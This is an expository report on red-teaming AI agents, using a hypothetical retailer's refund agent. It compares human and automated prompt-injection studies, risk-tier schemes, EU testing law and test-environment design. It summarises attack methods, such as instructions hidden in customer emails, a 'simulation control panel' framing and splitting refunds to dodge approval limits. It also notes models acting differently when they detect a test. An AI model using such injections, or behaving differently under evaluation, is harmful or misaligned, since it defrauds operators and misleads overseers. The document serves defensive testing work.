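*The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users of Crucible, a public platform with 30 puzzles about attacking language models. In a typical puzzle, the user has to make a model reveal a secret it has been instructed to keep. Users who automated at least part of their attack on a puzzle eventually solved it in 69.5% of cases, compared with 47.6% for users who worked by hand. Dreadnode, which employs the authors, owns the platform and has a commercial interest in automation.

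Nasr and colleagues, by contrast, found that people as a group succeeded in more scenarios than search software did. They tested both on 29 scenarios built from the AgentDojo test set, each combining a model with a defence. The software used one language model to rewrite earlier attacks and another to score the results, and it kept a varied pool of the best attacks. It succeeded in 69% of the scenarios within 800 attempts each. In an online contest with more than 500 participants, at least one person succeeded in every scenario.

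The first experiment compares people who used scripts with people who did not, rather than software with people. People wrote the scripts, and in 187 of the 347 automated cases they also attacked by hand. An average automated session had 472.5 attempts, while an average manual session had 8. Only 1.97% of all individual attempts worked, so the larger number of attempts alone could explain much of the difference in results.

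The groups also selected themselves. A visitor who typed a few prompts and left counted as a manual failure, and 41.1% of users never solved anything. Someone who can write an attack script probably also knows more about language models. Mulla and colleagues point out, however, that people are more likely to automate hard puzzles, which by itself would lower the success rate for automation. The researchers also had to infer which sessions were automated. They classed sessions with more than 1,000 requests as automated and those with ten or fewer as manual, and used a trained classifier and language models for less obvious cases. They admit that this probably mislabels some manual sessions. The 22-point gap is therefore weak evidence of how much a script would help a skilled tester.

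In the second experiment, the 100% is the combined result of many people. Usually several hundred people or fewer attacked a given scenario, each starting afresh, while the software had a single run. Nasr and colleagues expect that repeated runs would have helped the software considerably. Only three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, about two scenarios more than the software, and the other two did worse than it. A retailer that hires three testers gets results closer to those of these three people than to those of the whole group.

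The success rate in the same contest also depended heavily on what was counted. With a defence called MELON in place, 1.1% of submissions succeeded against GPT-5 at its medium reasoning setting and 2.4% at its low setting. Yet the crowd's success rate was 100%, because that rate counts a scenario as a success if any attack on it works.

So the two results are compatible. People who use software do better than people who don't, and many independent attackers do better than one run of a program. Both results fit the idea that people and software find different attacks. In one Crucible puzzle, a user's script got a model to reveal a forbidden table called "concessions" on its 614th request, by misspelling the name as "confessions" inside a comment. Few people would have kept going that long. In another puzzle, a user working by hand asked the model for the answer to a riddle without telling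 it the riddle, and got the secret on the twelfth attempt.

### What the public competitions measure

The largest collections of human attacks come from competitions run by the security company Gray Swan. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes the one held from 8 March to 6 April 2025, with the UK AI Security Institute among the sponsors. Almost 2,000 participants made about 1.8 million attempts on 22 models in 44 simulated deployments, and more than 62,000 attempts succeeded. Software judged each submission first, and participants could appeal to experts from the institute. Participants got every model to commit every type of violation the competition listed.

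Measured per user session, indirect prompt injection, the method that threatens the refund agent, succeeded 27.1% of the time, compared with 5.7% for direct attacks. The overall success rate was 12.7% per session, but about 3.4% per attempt across all 1.8 million attempts.

The researchers then selected 4,700 of the winning attacks and replayed them. Models broke the rules in 20% to 60% of cases with a single attempt per target action, and most did so in nearly all cases with ten attempts. The attacks also worked on two models that had not been in the contest. Software can easily reuse attacks that people have found, so human testing remains useful after the engagement ends.

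A second competition, in late 2025, was restricted to indirect injection. An attack succeeded only if the agent carried out the harmful action without revealing it in its final reply. This condition matters for fraud because a refund agent that failed the test would pay the attacker and then send a reply that raised no suspicion. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, report 8,648 successes in 271,588 attempts by 464 participants on 13 models. The success rate per attempt was 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Agents that call business tools, like the refund agent, were more vulnerable on average (4.82%) than coding agents (2.51%).

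Unlike a stranger writing to the retailer, the contestants saw the whole conversation up to the point of attack and knew the exact tool call they had to trigger, including its arguments. For this reason, Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound on how vulnerable the agents are to single-turn attacks. But the average includes many attempts by beginners, so a skilled attacker with the same information could do better. The format also excluded attacks like the umbrella case, because each contestant controlled only one piece of text and the agent had only one turn to respond.

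Gray Swan has since made the contest a regular event. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI developer Reflection, lists rounds in the first quarter of 2026 and in April, June, July and August. It also describes a three-week public bug bounty that awards prizes for successful indirect injections against production agents. Reflection co-sponsors the bounty and calls it the largest and most realistic AI red-teaming challenge so far. Because the targets are real products, the findings should be more informative about deployed agents than those from a simulated contest.

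### Whether AI attackers have caught up

In 2026, several groups used software to attack the scenarios from the late-2025 competition. *Agent Against Agent* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes PIMiner, a system that learns a library of attack strategies and applies it to models it has not attacked before. With only about ten queries per case, PIMiner succeeded in 76.2% of cases against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 42.9% against Claude Sonnet 4.5.

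The contestants' success rates were 8.5% against Gemini and 1.0% against Claude, but those rates count single attempts. If each attempt had succeeded independently at those rates, ten attempts would have produced at least one success in 59% of cases for Gemini and about 10% for Claude. PIMiner's rates are still higher, by a wide margin on Claude but by much less on Gemini than the single-attempt rates suggest. Its percentages match 16 and 9 successes in 21 cases, so the test was probably small. Given thousands of attempts, the contestants defeated Gemini in all 37 scenarios in the main rounds.

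OpenAI trained a much stronger attacker, described in *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026), by having a model attack a varied group of defending models while all of them learned. The attacker earned a reward for each valid attack, and a defender earned one for resisting and finishing its original task. GPT-Red is an adaptive attacker that can test its text on the target before submitting a final version. In the competition's scenarios, it found more working attacks than the human contestants. Even GPT-5.5, a general model without this training, roughly matched the contestants when it could submit only one attack. GPT-Red also successfully attacked a real vending machine operated by an AI agent.

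The humans in this comparison were contestants with mixed experience, not a professional team with two weeks for one system. GPT-Red may also have had better feedback, because Wallace and colleagues often gave it the probabilities that the target assigned to each piece of its own output. A contestant working through a web page would not normally get these.

In November 2026, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues at Google DeepMind suggested in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* that human red teaming may be approaching its limit on the newest models. They note that attacks from Gray Swan's competition now succeed less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models and some Claude models. But these are transfer attacks, which people developed against other models and someone then replayed against the newer ones. The low rate therefore does not show that the same people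 would fail if they attacked the new models directly.

In their own test, Kurakin and colleagues assigned teams of AI agents to each attack. The agents could see the best attempts so far and leave notes for one another, and each team started with a different strategy. The teams reliably succeeded against models that had looked robust on public tests, and more capable attackers did better. The target was always one harmless tool call unrelated to the user's request, such as logging someone's vital signs during a tutoring task. The researchers chose harmless targets to separate a model's resistance to foreign instructions from its ability to recognise danger. As with harmless markers, a success does not show that the model would obey a dangerous instruction. The researchers also switched off the Gemini defences that work outside the model, so the results are weak evidence about complete products.

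AI attackers now appear to be better than most people at the narrow task of writing a hidden text that makes a known model take a known action. A retailer that pays experts to write such texts by hand for two weeks is probably wasting money. But in all these experiments, the organisers chose the goal and where to put the hostile text. No experiment required an attacker to discover that the refund agent reads delivery notes, or that two refunds of 480 dollars avoid the approval that a single refund of 960 dollars would need.

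People should have their greatest advantage in this part of the work, but the experiments did not measure it, and there are signs that it will shrink. ZwillGen's testers found that an agent may disclose its capabilities in ordinary conversation and may work out a route that a human attacker would otherwise have had to research. An attacking model could use the same information. A direct test would give an expert team and an AI attacker two weeks each to attack the same deployed system, starting with only an email address, and then compare their findings. Until someone runs that test, a certifier has reason to keep people in charge of choosing targets and to let software write most of the attacks.

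Good software is also hard to get. Kurakin and colleagues observe that most research groups keep their adaptive attackers private for fear of misuse. The one open-source attacker they could reproduce, Siren, had a very low success rate even against an older generation of models. An outside tester who relied on it might wrongly conclude that the refund agent was safe.

### Cost and the choice of testers

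Competitions generate attack attempts at very low cost. The spring 2025 contest had a prize pool of $171,800, or less than $3 per successful attack, and the late-2025 contest had $40,000, or just under $5 per successful attack. These figures exclude the cost of the platform and judging, as well as the unpaid time of everyone who won nothing. A competition also needs a target that strangers can attack freely, which most retailers would not want to offer. With a hired team, the retailer pays for thirty working days even if the testers find nothing.

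Automation can free some of that time. Dheekonda and colleagues claim that their agent cuts an AI red-teaming project from weeks to hours, because testers can describe a goal in ordinary language instead of assembling attacks in code. Their only evidence is the Llama Scout test, whose target was not an agent. Even if the claim holds more widely, the time saved is in building and running attacks, and someone still has to understand the retailer's refund process.

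Mulla and colleagues recommend that people find promising lines of attack and that software explore the variations. This is plausible, but their data do not clearly support it. Users who mixed manual and automated sessions solved 63.1% of their puzzles, while users who automated everything solved 76.9%. Perhaps people mixed methods mainly when they were stuck, in which case the lower rate would reflect harder puzzles.

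Who does the testing can matter as much as how many people do it. In the late-2025 competition, Dziemian and colleagues identified five families of attacks that worked across several scenarios with very little change. A single participant contributed all the attacks in four of these families. Attacks in the most successful family told the agent that it was inside a simulation with a control panel, and they worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. Without that participant, the competition might have made many agents look safer than they were.

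A buyer can learn something about this variation by hiring two teams that do not share their results. Suppose the first finds six weaknesses in the refund agent, the second finds five, and three appear on both lists. The second team found three of the first team's six, or half. If it was equally good at finding everything else, its five are half of the total, which suggests there are ten. Together the teams found eight, so about two remain undiscovered. Biologists use the same reasoning to estimate animal populations from repeated catches. The estimate is likely to be too low, because both teams will tend to find the easy weaknesses and miss the difficult ones.

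### When the team finds nothing

When a red team finds no failures, the result is reassuring only in proportion to the effort behind it. Suppose the refund agent pays out on 0.5% of hostile emails, the rate per attempt that contestants achieved against Claude Opus 4.5, and that each email succeeds or fails independently. A team that sends 200 emails then has a 37% chance of seeing no unauthorised refunds (0.995^200), while a criminal who later sends 1,000 has a 99% chance of getting at least one unauthorised refund.

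If 200 attempts all fail, the retailer can be 95% confident that the true success rate for such attempts is below about 1.5%. With thousands of emails arriving each month, a 1.5% success rate could still be expensive. As with an automated test, the figure applies only to the kinds of attack the team tried.

Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 published defences, most of which had reported attack success rates near zero. Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. Against MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist injections, AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded 2% of the time, while the attacks found by their search succeeded 96% of the time. They conclude that the most any such evaluation can do is "fail to prove that the defense is broken".

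Red teamers given more time do not necessarily run out of successful attacks. In the late-2025 competition, the number of successful attacks on each model rose roughly in line with the number of attempts, so contestants were still succeeding at much the same rate when it closed. Claude Opus 4.5 withstood their attacks in 24 of 37 scenarios, but a longer contest might have reduced that number.

A report with no findings should therefore give the hours the team worked, what it tried, what access it had, which categories it skipped and any obstacles it met. If the retailer's fraud department blocked the testers' accounts on the third day, that is a good sign about the fraud department, but the agent itself went largely untested. The retailer can also check the team by leaving a known weakness in the test copy of the agent, such as a lookup tool that returns any customer's record. If three testers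 spend two weeks on the agent and miss it, the absence of other findings is very weak evidence that the agent has no other weaknesses.

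## Matching the tests to the risk of the system

Companies and certifiers sort systems into risk tiers, classes based on the harm a system could do. The tier determines how hard testers have to attack the system. For example, thirty working days of skilled attack may be justified for an agent that can send money to strangers, but that much effort makes little sense for an agent that drafts answers for an employee who reads each one before sending it.

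### What makes an agent risky

Six properties of an agent matter most: its autonomy (how far it acts without a person's involvement), its authority (what its tools allow it to do), the sensitivity of the data it can reach, how easily someone can reverse its actions, how much text from outsiders it reads, and whether it works with other agents.

The refund agent can issue refunds of up to 500 dollars without approval and can open any customer's record. The retailer may recover some of the money it pays out wrongly, but it cannot take back a customer's address once the agent has emailed it to a stranger. Nearly everything the agent reads comes from outsiders. It has no links to other agents, so its mistakes cannot spread through them.

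Assessors should judge these properties together. A stranger has no way to influence an agent that reads only what the finance director types, even if it can pay out a million dollars. Strangers also have little to gain from an agent that reads thousands of their emails but can only sort them into folders. The refund agent is risky because it reads strangers' emails and can also pay money and open records. To place it in a tier, an assessor has to ask what a stranger's text could make it do before anyone stopped it.

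### How four schemes rank the refund agent

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) ranks agents by the user's role. At level 1 the user is an operator, who directs the work and gets help on request. At level 2 the user is a collaborator, who shares the planning and can take over at any time. At level 3 the user is a consultant, whom the agent asks for advice. At level 4 the user is an approver, who only clears obstacles and signs off on consequential actions. At level 5 the user is an observer, with access to the logs and an emergency switch. The refund agent is at level 4 because it does everything itself but waits for an employee to approve refunds above 500 dollars.

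Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design decision, separate from the agent's capabilities and tools. In one of their examples, an agent that can only use a calculator runs all day without supervision. It has high autonomy but can do almost nothing, so the autonomy level alone is a poor guide to harm. They also question the gap in risk between the top two levels. If a level 4 agent can do something dangerous as soon as its user clicks "approve", it poses a similar risk to a level 5 agent that needs no approval.

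Under one proposal, a third party would issue autonomy certificates. Each would state the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate with a given model, prompts, tools and environment. The developer would submit a private copy of the agent and evidence that it stays at or below the claimed level, and the third party would run its own tests. A new tool or environment could invalidate the certificate, and the developer would then have to renew it.

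To find the level, testers would first run the agent on a set of tasks without any help. If it missed a target success rate, they would add approvals, then advice, then closer collaboration, until it reached the target. The least help it needs determines its level. A clumsy agent could therefore get a low level merely because it can't manage alone. The tasks are also ordinary ones, so the test does not show whether an attacker could talk the agent out of asking for approval. If the refund tool itself rejects unapproved payments above 500 dollars, the refund agent stays at level 4 whatever instructions it receives by email. If the limit appears only in the prompt, a successful injection makes the agent pay any amount without asking for approval. A certifier would therefore have to check whether the agent keeps its level under attack.

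Liu, Saxena and Asthana (2026), in *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)*, give an agent a score from 1 to 3 on each of twelve dimensions:

- autonomy, the scope of its decisions and how far its actions chain together;
- authority to act, reach into other systems and the number of people it could harm;
- memory, reversibility and control over other agents;
- sensitivity of data, harm from combining data and the routes by which data can leave.

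A score of 3 on any dimension puts the agent in tier 3, the highest, and so does level 5 autonomy on Feng and colleagues' scale. Liu and colleagues chose this rule so that low scores on many harmless properties could not offset a high score on one dangerous property. Their formula also includes an average score with a threshold of 1.5, but the average never changes the result. An agent can average 1.5 only if it scores 2 or higher on at least one dimension, which already puts it in tier 2 or higher.

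The refund agent scores 3 for authority because it can execute transactions. It also scores 3 for long-term memory and for dealing with the public, so it belongs in tier 3. The recommended controls for that tier include third-party validation, continuous monitoring, reports to regulators and possibly board approval.

Yet a retailer could also use the paper to justify tier 2. Liu and colleagues put transaction agents, which handle purchases, payments and claims, in tier 2 in their worked examples. They score such an agent's authority as 1, which their rubric reserves for agents that only read or advise. They score its memory as 2, although they describe it as keeping an account history across sessions, which should score 3. Elsewhere they give customer-service agents that resolve tickets independently as an example of autonomous agents, which are in tier 3. The refund agent fits both descriptions.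 Liu and colleagues call the scores illustrative and tell users to assess the specific system, but a retailer might still copy the tier 2 example because it is more convenient.

The rubric also has a more basic gap for adversarial testing, because none of its twelve dimensions measures how much text from outsiders the agent reads. An agent that reads strangers' emails could get the same scores as one that reads only forms filled in by staff.

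*Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) ranks systems in four tiers by the consequences of failure and sets testing requirements for each. The critical tier, which includes healthcare and critical infrastructure, covers systems that could cause irreversible harm. These need a formal safety analysis and independent red teaming. High-tier systems, such as those that manage financial accounts, could cause significant but recoverable harm and need extensive structured testing. Moderate-tier systems, such as scheduling and research assistants, need standard evaluations and automated monitoring. Low-tier systems, such as drafting tools whose output a person reviews, need only a light self-assessment.

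Under this scheme the refund agent probably belongs in the high tier, so the retailer would not need an independent red team. But someone could argue for the critical tier because leaking customer addresses does irreversible harm. The paper's main example, an agent that drafts clinical notes, can also be read two ways. A physician reviews every note, so by function the agent belongs in the low tier, which covers reviewed drafting, but Syed and colleagues put it in the critical tier because of the medical setting. They acknowledge that nobody has validated their framework.

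The 2026 Singapore Consensus, a report on AI safety research with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, avoids fixed tiers. In its companion report on agents, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) set out a principle called validated deployment, which requires tests and release criteria to reflect the agent's autonomy, the sensitivity of its field and the scope of its capabilities. The deploying company sets the criteria and decides how much autonomy to allow, and third-party evaluators check in realistic environments that the agent meets the criteria. A careful retailer can therefore consider everything relevant, but the principle sets no minimum that a careless retailer would have to meet.

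| Scheme | Ranks by | Refund agent | What follows for testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues | The user's role | Level 4 of 5 | Closer evaluation of how the agent plans |
| Liu and colleagues | Highest of twelve scores | Tier 3 of 3, or tier 2 by their example | Third-party validation in tier 3 |
| Syed and colleagues | Consequences of failure | High, the second of four tiers | Extensive structured testing |
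| Bengio and colleagues | Autonomy, field and capabilities, without fixed classes | No set place | Third parties check the retailer's criteria |

The schemes also differ on how much human approval reduces risk. Suppose an employee had to approve every refund. The agent would stay at level 4, where users already approve consequential actions, and in ARC's tier 3, because it has memory and deals with the public. Under Syed and colleagues' scheme, the retailer could argue that the agent now only drafts refunds for review and belongs in the low tier. The approval step makes the agent safer only if the employee reads the requests, and none of the schemes measures that when assigning a tier.

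### What European law requires

The EU AI Act assigns duties mainly according to a system's purpose. Syed and colleagues point out that no article of the Act defines an agent or bases a risk class on autonomy. As far as they can establish, the term "agentic AI" entered binding EU law only in July 2026, as an example in a list of codes for the technologies an assessment body is competent to assess.

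Suppliers of the most powerful models have the clearest duty to test. The EU AI Act's *Article 55* requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to conduct and document adversarial testing. These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, explain that the testing may be internal, external or both, so a supplier can comply using only its own staff. If the refund agent is built on such a model, the supplier has to test the model, but Article 55 does not cover the retailer's refund tool or its 500-dollar limit.

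Article 15 covers whole systems, but only those the Act classes as high-risk. These systems must achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lifecycle. Nolte and colleagues read robustness as protection against accidental errors and cybersecurity as protection against deliberate attacks. They note that the wording is slightly stricter for errors. A system must be "as resilient as possible" against errors but only "resilient" against attackers, perhaps because a provider has less control over what attackers do.

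Article 15 lists several attacks that providers must address where appropriate, including poisoned training data and inputs designed to mislead a model. The list is not exhaustive, and although it does not name prompt injection, an instruction hidden in an email is an input designed to mislead. The article does not require a red team or set a maximum attack success rate. The Act leaves such details to technical standards, and a provider that follows an approved standard is presumed to comply.

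Article 15 does not yet apply because the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use and 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety legislation. High-risk uses include employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, according to the National Law Review.

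Paying refunds is not one of these uses, so Article 15 would not apply to the retailer even if its agent could refund 50,000 dollars without approval. If the retailer also let the agent decide which customers are creditworthy enough to pay in instalments, the agent would probably count as high-risk from December 2027. An agent that is not high-risk under the AI Act can therefore still be unsafe to leave untested.

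The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, covers the security of financial firms' computer systems. Under Article 26, supervisors select firms that must undergo threat-led penetration tests, normally at least every three years. The testers imitate the methods of real attackers who threaten the firm, and they work on the live systems behind several or all of its critical or important functions. DORA has no separate testing rule for AI agents, but a test can include a bank's agent if the agent supports one of those functions.

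Article 27 requires testers to have a strong reputation and expertise in threat intelligence, penetration testing and red teaming. They also need certification or a formal code of conduct, independent assurance that they manage the risks of the test, and professional indemnity insurance. A firm may use its own staff if the supervisor approves, the firm has dedicated enough resources and avoided conflicts of interest, and the threat intelligence comes from outside. Even then, it must hire external testers for every third test. Banks that the European Central Bank classes as significant may use only external testers.

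### OWASP's simple and advanced systems

A retailer outside the financial sector has to choose its own testers, and most of the vendors it finds will claim to do AI red teaming. In February 2026, OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used guidance on software security, issued criteria for choosing between vendors. OWASP distinguishes simple systems, such as chatbots and applications that look up documents to answer questions, from advanced systems, such as agents that call tools and workflows with several agents.

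Help Net Security's *Picking an AI red teaming vendor is getting harder* describes what the criteria require for each class. For a simple system, a vendor should be able to test jailbreaks, prompt injection, data leakage and manipulation of the documents the system retrieves, using conversations of several turns. For an advanced system, it should also test whether an attacker can:

- alter the inputs of a tool call;
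- get an agent with ordinary rights to use an administrator's tools;
- plant instructions in memory;
- pass harmful content from one agent to another.

The refund agent counts as advanced because it calls tools and keeps case notes. Tests that carry information from one session to the next are therefore a basic requirement for it.

OWASP's warning signs are useful at any tier. They include stock jailbreak collections presented as original work, promises of complete coverage, and tests that cover only the model's written output. A vendor that never checks the refund agent's tool calls would show the last of these signs. Buyers should also ask how the vendor calculates its scores and whether someone else could reproduce them, and they should expect people to verify severe findings.

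The German security firm usd, which sells penetration tests, reviewed the criteria in *OWASP "Vendor Evaluation Criteria for AI Red Teaming Providers & Tooling v1.0"* (2026). It considers the two classes, simple and advanced, too broad because a supposedly simple chatbot may process sensitive data, connect to internal systems or trigger actions. The last case is less of a problem for the criteria than usd suggests, since a chatbot that triggers actions through tools would count as advanced. The concern about data is stronger, because a chatbot that answers questions from confidential personnel files counts as simple even though one successful attack could expose the whole workforce's data.

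usd also objects that the guide gives too much prominence to automated tools and pays too little attention to the websites, apps and permissions around the AI. The firm earns money from the human testing it recommends, but the experiments on human and automated attackers give some support to its view that people should direct the work.

OWASP's two classes are best treated as a guide to the skills a vendor needs, not to how much testing a system needs. *AI Red Teaming*, a separate OWASP advice page, recommends assessing each system's risk by its autonomy, data sensitivity and potential impact, which would identify the personnel chatbot's risk.

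### Which tests each tier needs

Different parties control different layers of the system, so they cannot all run the same tests. Bengio and colleagues expect model developers to attack the model before release and agent developers to red-team the agent, including its use of tools. The company that deploys the agent tests its own tool connections, settings and outside software.

Three tiers are enough to decide who should attack each layer. A system is in the low tier if it only reads or drafts, has no confidential data, and a person checks its output before it has any effect. A system is in the medium tier if it acts by itself, but its owner can state the largest possible loss, absorb it and reverse most of it. A system is in the high tier if a successful attack could cause harm that is irreversible, has no clear limit or falls on people outside the company.

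| System layer | Low tier | Medium tier | High tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Supplier's adversarial tests (rule), repeated by software (inference) | As in the low tier | As in the low tier |
| Prompts and incoming material | Tests by outsiders (rule); software is enough (inference) | Add an internal human team (inference) | Add an independent human team (inference) |
| Tools and permissions | Tests by outsiders (rule); software is enough (inference) | Add an internal human team (inference) | Add an independent human team (inference) |
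| Memory and stored records | Software (inference) | Internal human team (inference) | Independent human team (inference) |
| Human approval | Internal human team (inference) | Internal human team (inference) | Independent human team (inference) |
| Messages between agents | Software (inference) | Internal human team (inference) | Independent human team (inference) |
| Whole system in live use | No separate test (inference) | No separate test (inference) | DORA test for selected financial firms (rule) |

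In the table, "rule" means a law or a certificate's requirement. The rule for models, Article 55, binds only suppliers of models with systemic risk. The rules for incoming material and tools are AIUC-1's requirements for tests by outsiders. These bind only companies that want that certificate, and they don't specify how much of the testing people do.

The remaining cells are inferences from how the tests work. Software suits the model layer in every tier because the model is the same for every buyer and the attacks are easy to repeat. Memory needs human testers from the medium tier upwards because software often misses attacks spread over several emails.

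Even in the low tier, the team should test the person who approves the system's output, because the tier depends on someone checking it. Software cannot easily detect whether that person reads what she approves. The team could slip ten bad drafts into a day's work and count how many she catches. Bengio and colleagues cite work by Google DeepMind on attacks that exploit approval fatigue, so a real attacker might first send her a long series of harmless requests.

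The case for an independent team in the high tier is that employees may share the assumptions behind the design and may have reasons to want the system released. Liu et al. and Syed et al. also recommend outside scrutiny in their top tiers, but neither paper tests whether outsiders find more problems than a company's own team.

Suppose the retailer caps the refund agent's total payments at 10,000 dollars a day, notices fraud within a day and can afford that loss. The financial risk alone would put the agent in the medium tier. But the agent can also look up any customer's record and email the contents to whoever wrote in, which puts it in the high tier. An independent team should therefore attack its incoming material, tools, memory and approval process.

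The retailer now restricts the lookup tool to records that belong to the address receiving the reply. A stranger may still trick the agent into paying him, but he can no longer use the tool to get another customer's address. If the case notes are also kept separate for each customer, the agent moves down to the medium tier, and the retailer can use its own human team alongside the outside tests that AIUC-1 requires. Before the retailer relies on the lower tier, someone should confirm that the restriction works, which software can do well by requesting other customers' records from thousands of test addresses. If the retailer later lets the agent change the delivery address for any order, the agent returns to the high tier, because a stranger could redirect someone else's parcel.

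The first change would not alter the agent's classification under three of the four schemes. The agent would still be at level 4, score 3 for authority and memory in ARC, and resemble the account-management systems in Syed and colleagues' high tier. If the tier stays the same after a real reduction in risk, the retailer has little reason to make the reduction. The change could matter under Bengio and colleagues' principle, which takes the scope of the agent's capabilities into account.

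### The temptation to choose a low tier

The owner of a system usually assigns its tier, and a higher tier means more tests, more cost and a later release, so an obvious objection to tiers is that owners will understate the risk. Scores can be too low even without that incentive. Liu and colleagues, who admit that their scores depend on interpretation, were not selling a refund agent, but they still gave their transaction agent, which executes payments, the score for read-only access. The correct score under their own rubric would have put it in tier 3.

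The rule that one high score decides the tier is harder to evade when a system is risky in several ways. To get the refund agent out of tier 3, the retailer would have to understate its authority, its memory and its exposure to the public. In the paper's profile of a decision support system, only data sensitivity scores 3, so an owner who describes regulated data as merely confidential moves the whole system down to tier 2.

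Feng and colleagues propose that a third party check the claimed level, which more directly addresses the incentive to understate it. The owner would have to hand over a working agent, so a flattering description would not be enough. Checking every claim would use up much of the money that tiers are supposed to save. A certifier could instead check all claims just below the top tier, where the temptation is greatest, and a random sample of the rest. Two people could also score the same agent separately, since a large difference between their scores would show that the description is too vague to support a tier.

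ZwillGen's testers often find that a system can do more than its product team intended, so an owner may choose too low a tier in good faith. It would make sense to treat the first tier as provisional until testers have spent a day or two mapping the agent's actual permissions, and then decide how much further testing it needs. If they discover that the lookup tool can open every record, the retailer should raise the tier before booking the rest of the work.

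A correct tier can also become wrong later. Liu and colleagues, Feng and colleagues and Syed and colleagues all call for a new assessment after significant changes, such as changes to an agent's tools. For systems with several agents, Liu and colleagues assign every agent the highest tier that any of them has, so an owner cannot hide a dangerous agent among harmless ones. Bengio and colleagues describe an approach from Amazon's cloud division in which a system automatically loses autonomy when it detects a security event. The refund agent, for example, could lose permission to issue refunds without approval after an unusual run of them. This limits the damage from a tier that was too low, provided the detection does not rely on the agent's own report of its actions.

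Stricter classification also adds a burden. Liu and colleagues raise this objection to their own scheme, using the example of software that listens to medical consultations in Britain's National Health Service. The software had high-risk features but, in their view, greatly improved clinical efficiency. They reply that identifying a danger early lets developers build in safeguards, which is reasonable but does not address the added burden. Of their seven example profiles, four are in the top tier and none is in the lowest. If most agents need third-party validation, skilled testers will have less time for the ones that could do the most harm.

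AIUC-1 avoids part of the problem because it has no risk tiers for an owner to understate. But the retailer still helps define which system the certificate covers and which requirements apply. If the retailer describes the refund agent as an email assistant and leaves the refund tool out of scope, the tests will miss the most dangerous part of the system. A buyer should compare the certificate's scope with the permissions the agent has when deployed.

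## Setting up a test that is realistic and contained

The safest way to test the refund agent would be to give a copy of its model ten invented customers and no way to pay anyone, but the results would be weak evidence about the agent the retailer runs. Testers could instead attack the live agent, with its real refund tool and customer records. Those results would be much more convincing, but a successful attack might send a stranger real money or a real customer's address. Most test environments fall between these two, and the test report has to describe the compromise because it limits what a reader can conclude.

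### Building the test copy

Version pinning means fixing and recording everything that affects the agent's behaviour: the model, prompts, tool code, permissions, limits and the case notes it starts with. A supplier may offer its model under a general name that always points to the newest version, so the retailer should ask for a dated version. If the model changes halfway through a two-week test, each week's findings apply to a different agent, and the certifier has no single version to name on the certificate. If the supplier also runs filters that the retailer cannot pin, the testers can only record the test dates, and their conclusions cover the agent as it ran on those days.

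The testers also need a staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing. It is production-equivalent if it differs from the live system only in its data and outside connections. The software around a model can greatly change the results. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the tendency of the company's models to attack infrastructure during one hacking test can fall by a factor of more than 100 when they run with ChatGPT's instructions and surrounding software.

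For the refund agent, it is better to run the real refund tool's code and send its payments to a test account than to use a fake tool that approves every request. With the fake tool, testers would report payments that the real one might have blocked for lack of a matching order. The report should list every remaining difference from the real system. For example, if the employee who approves large refunds is absent from the test, the testers can't conclude anything about human approval.

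Synthetic data lets testers cause a data leak without exposing real customers' data. The records need to be as untidy as real ones, with old accounts, long delivery notes and customers who share a name, because tidy records may hide a weakness in the lookup tool. Invented email addresses must not belong to anyone, or the agent may write to a real person. Addresses ending in ".test" are safe because nobody can register them, but they look artificial. Models may behave differently when they recognise a test, so good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence of good behaviour in use. The retailer can avoid both problems by registering an ordinary-looking domain and using it for the invented addresses.

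Even a good copy may differ from the live system in ways nobody noticed. After the main test, the testers could send a few of the emails that worked on the copy to the live agent from their own accounts, with refunds limited to a few dollars on their own cards. If the live agent pays, the finding clearly applies to it. If it refuses, the retailer should find out why before dismissing the finding.

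### What access and safeguards let a report conclude

Testers can get anything from the agent's email address to its full source code. With only the address, they perform what the security industry calls a black-box test.

| What the testers get | What their report can conclude | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Only the email address | What a stranger could do in the time the testers had | What a patient attacker could learn over several months |
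| Customer accounts, prompts and tool definitions as well | What a well-informed customer could do | What the agent did that its replies don't show |
| Code, logs and configuration as well | Which layer failed, and whether the flaw occurs elsewhere | How likely an outsider is to find the flaw |
| The developer's methods and results, but no agent | Whether the developer tested it sensibly | Whether new attacks would succeed |

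OpenAI used the last arrangement when it tested whether an attacker could retrain one of its models to help with biological or cyber attacks. Repeating that work would have taken a lot of resources, so outside assessors spent several weeks reviewing OpenAI's methods and results. Their comments led to changes in the final process. Attacking a refund agent takes far fewer resources, so a certifier should not accept a review of the retailer's own tests as a substitute.

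The testers must also decide whether to leave on the safeguards around the model, such as filters and monitors. Suppose the retailer has a filter that removes hidden text from emails, and none of 1,000 hostile emails gets a refund with the filter on, but 30 do with it off. The certificate should depend on the first result, because customers will use the agent with the filter on. The second result shows that the model alone resists 97% of the emails, so an attacker who got past the filter could expect about one refund for every 33 attempts. A report that gives only one of these results should state whether the safeguards were on.

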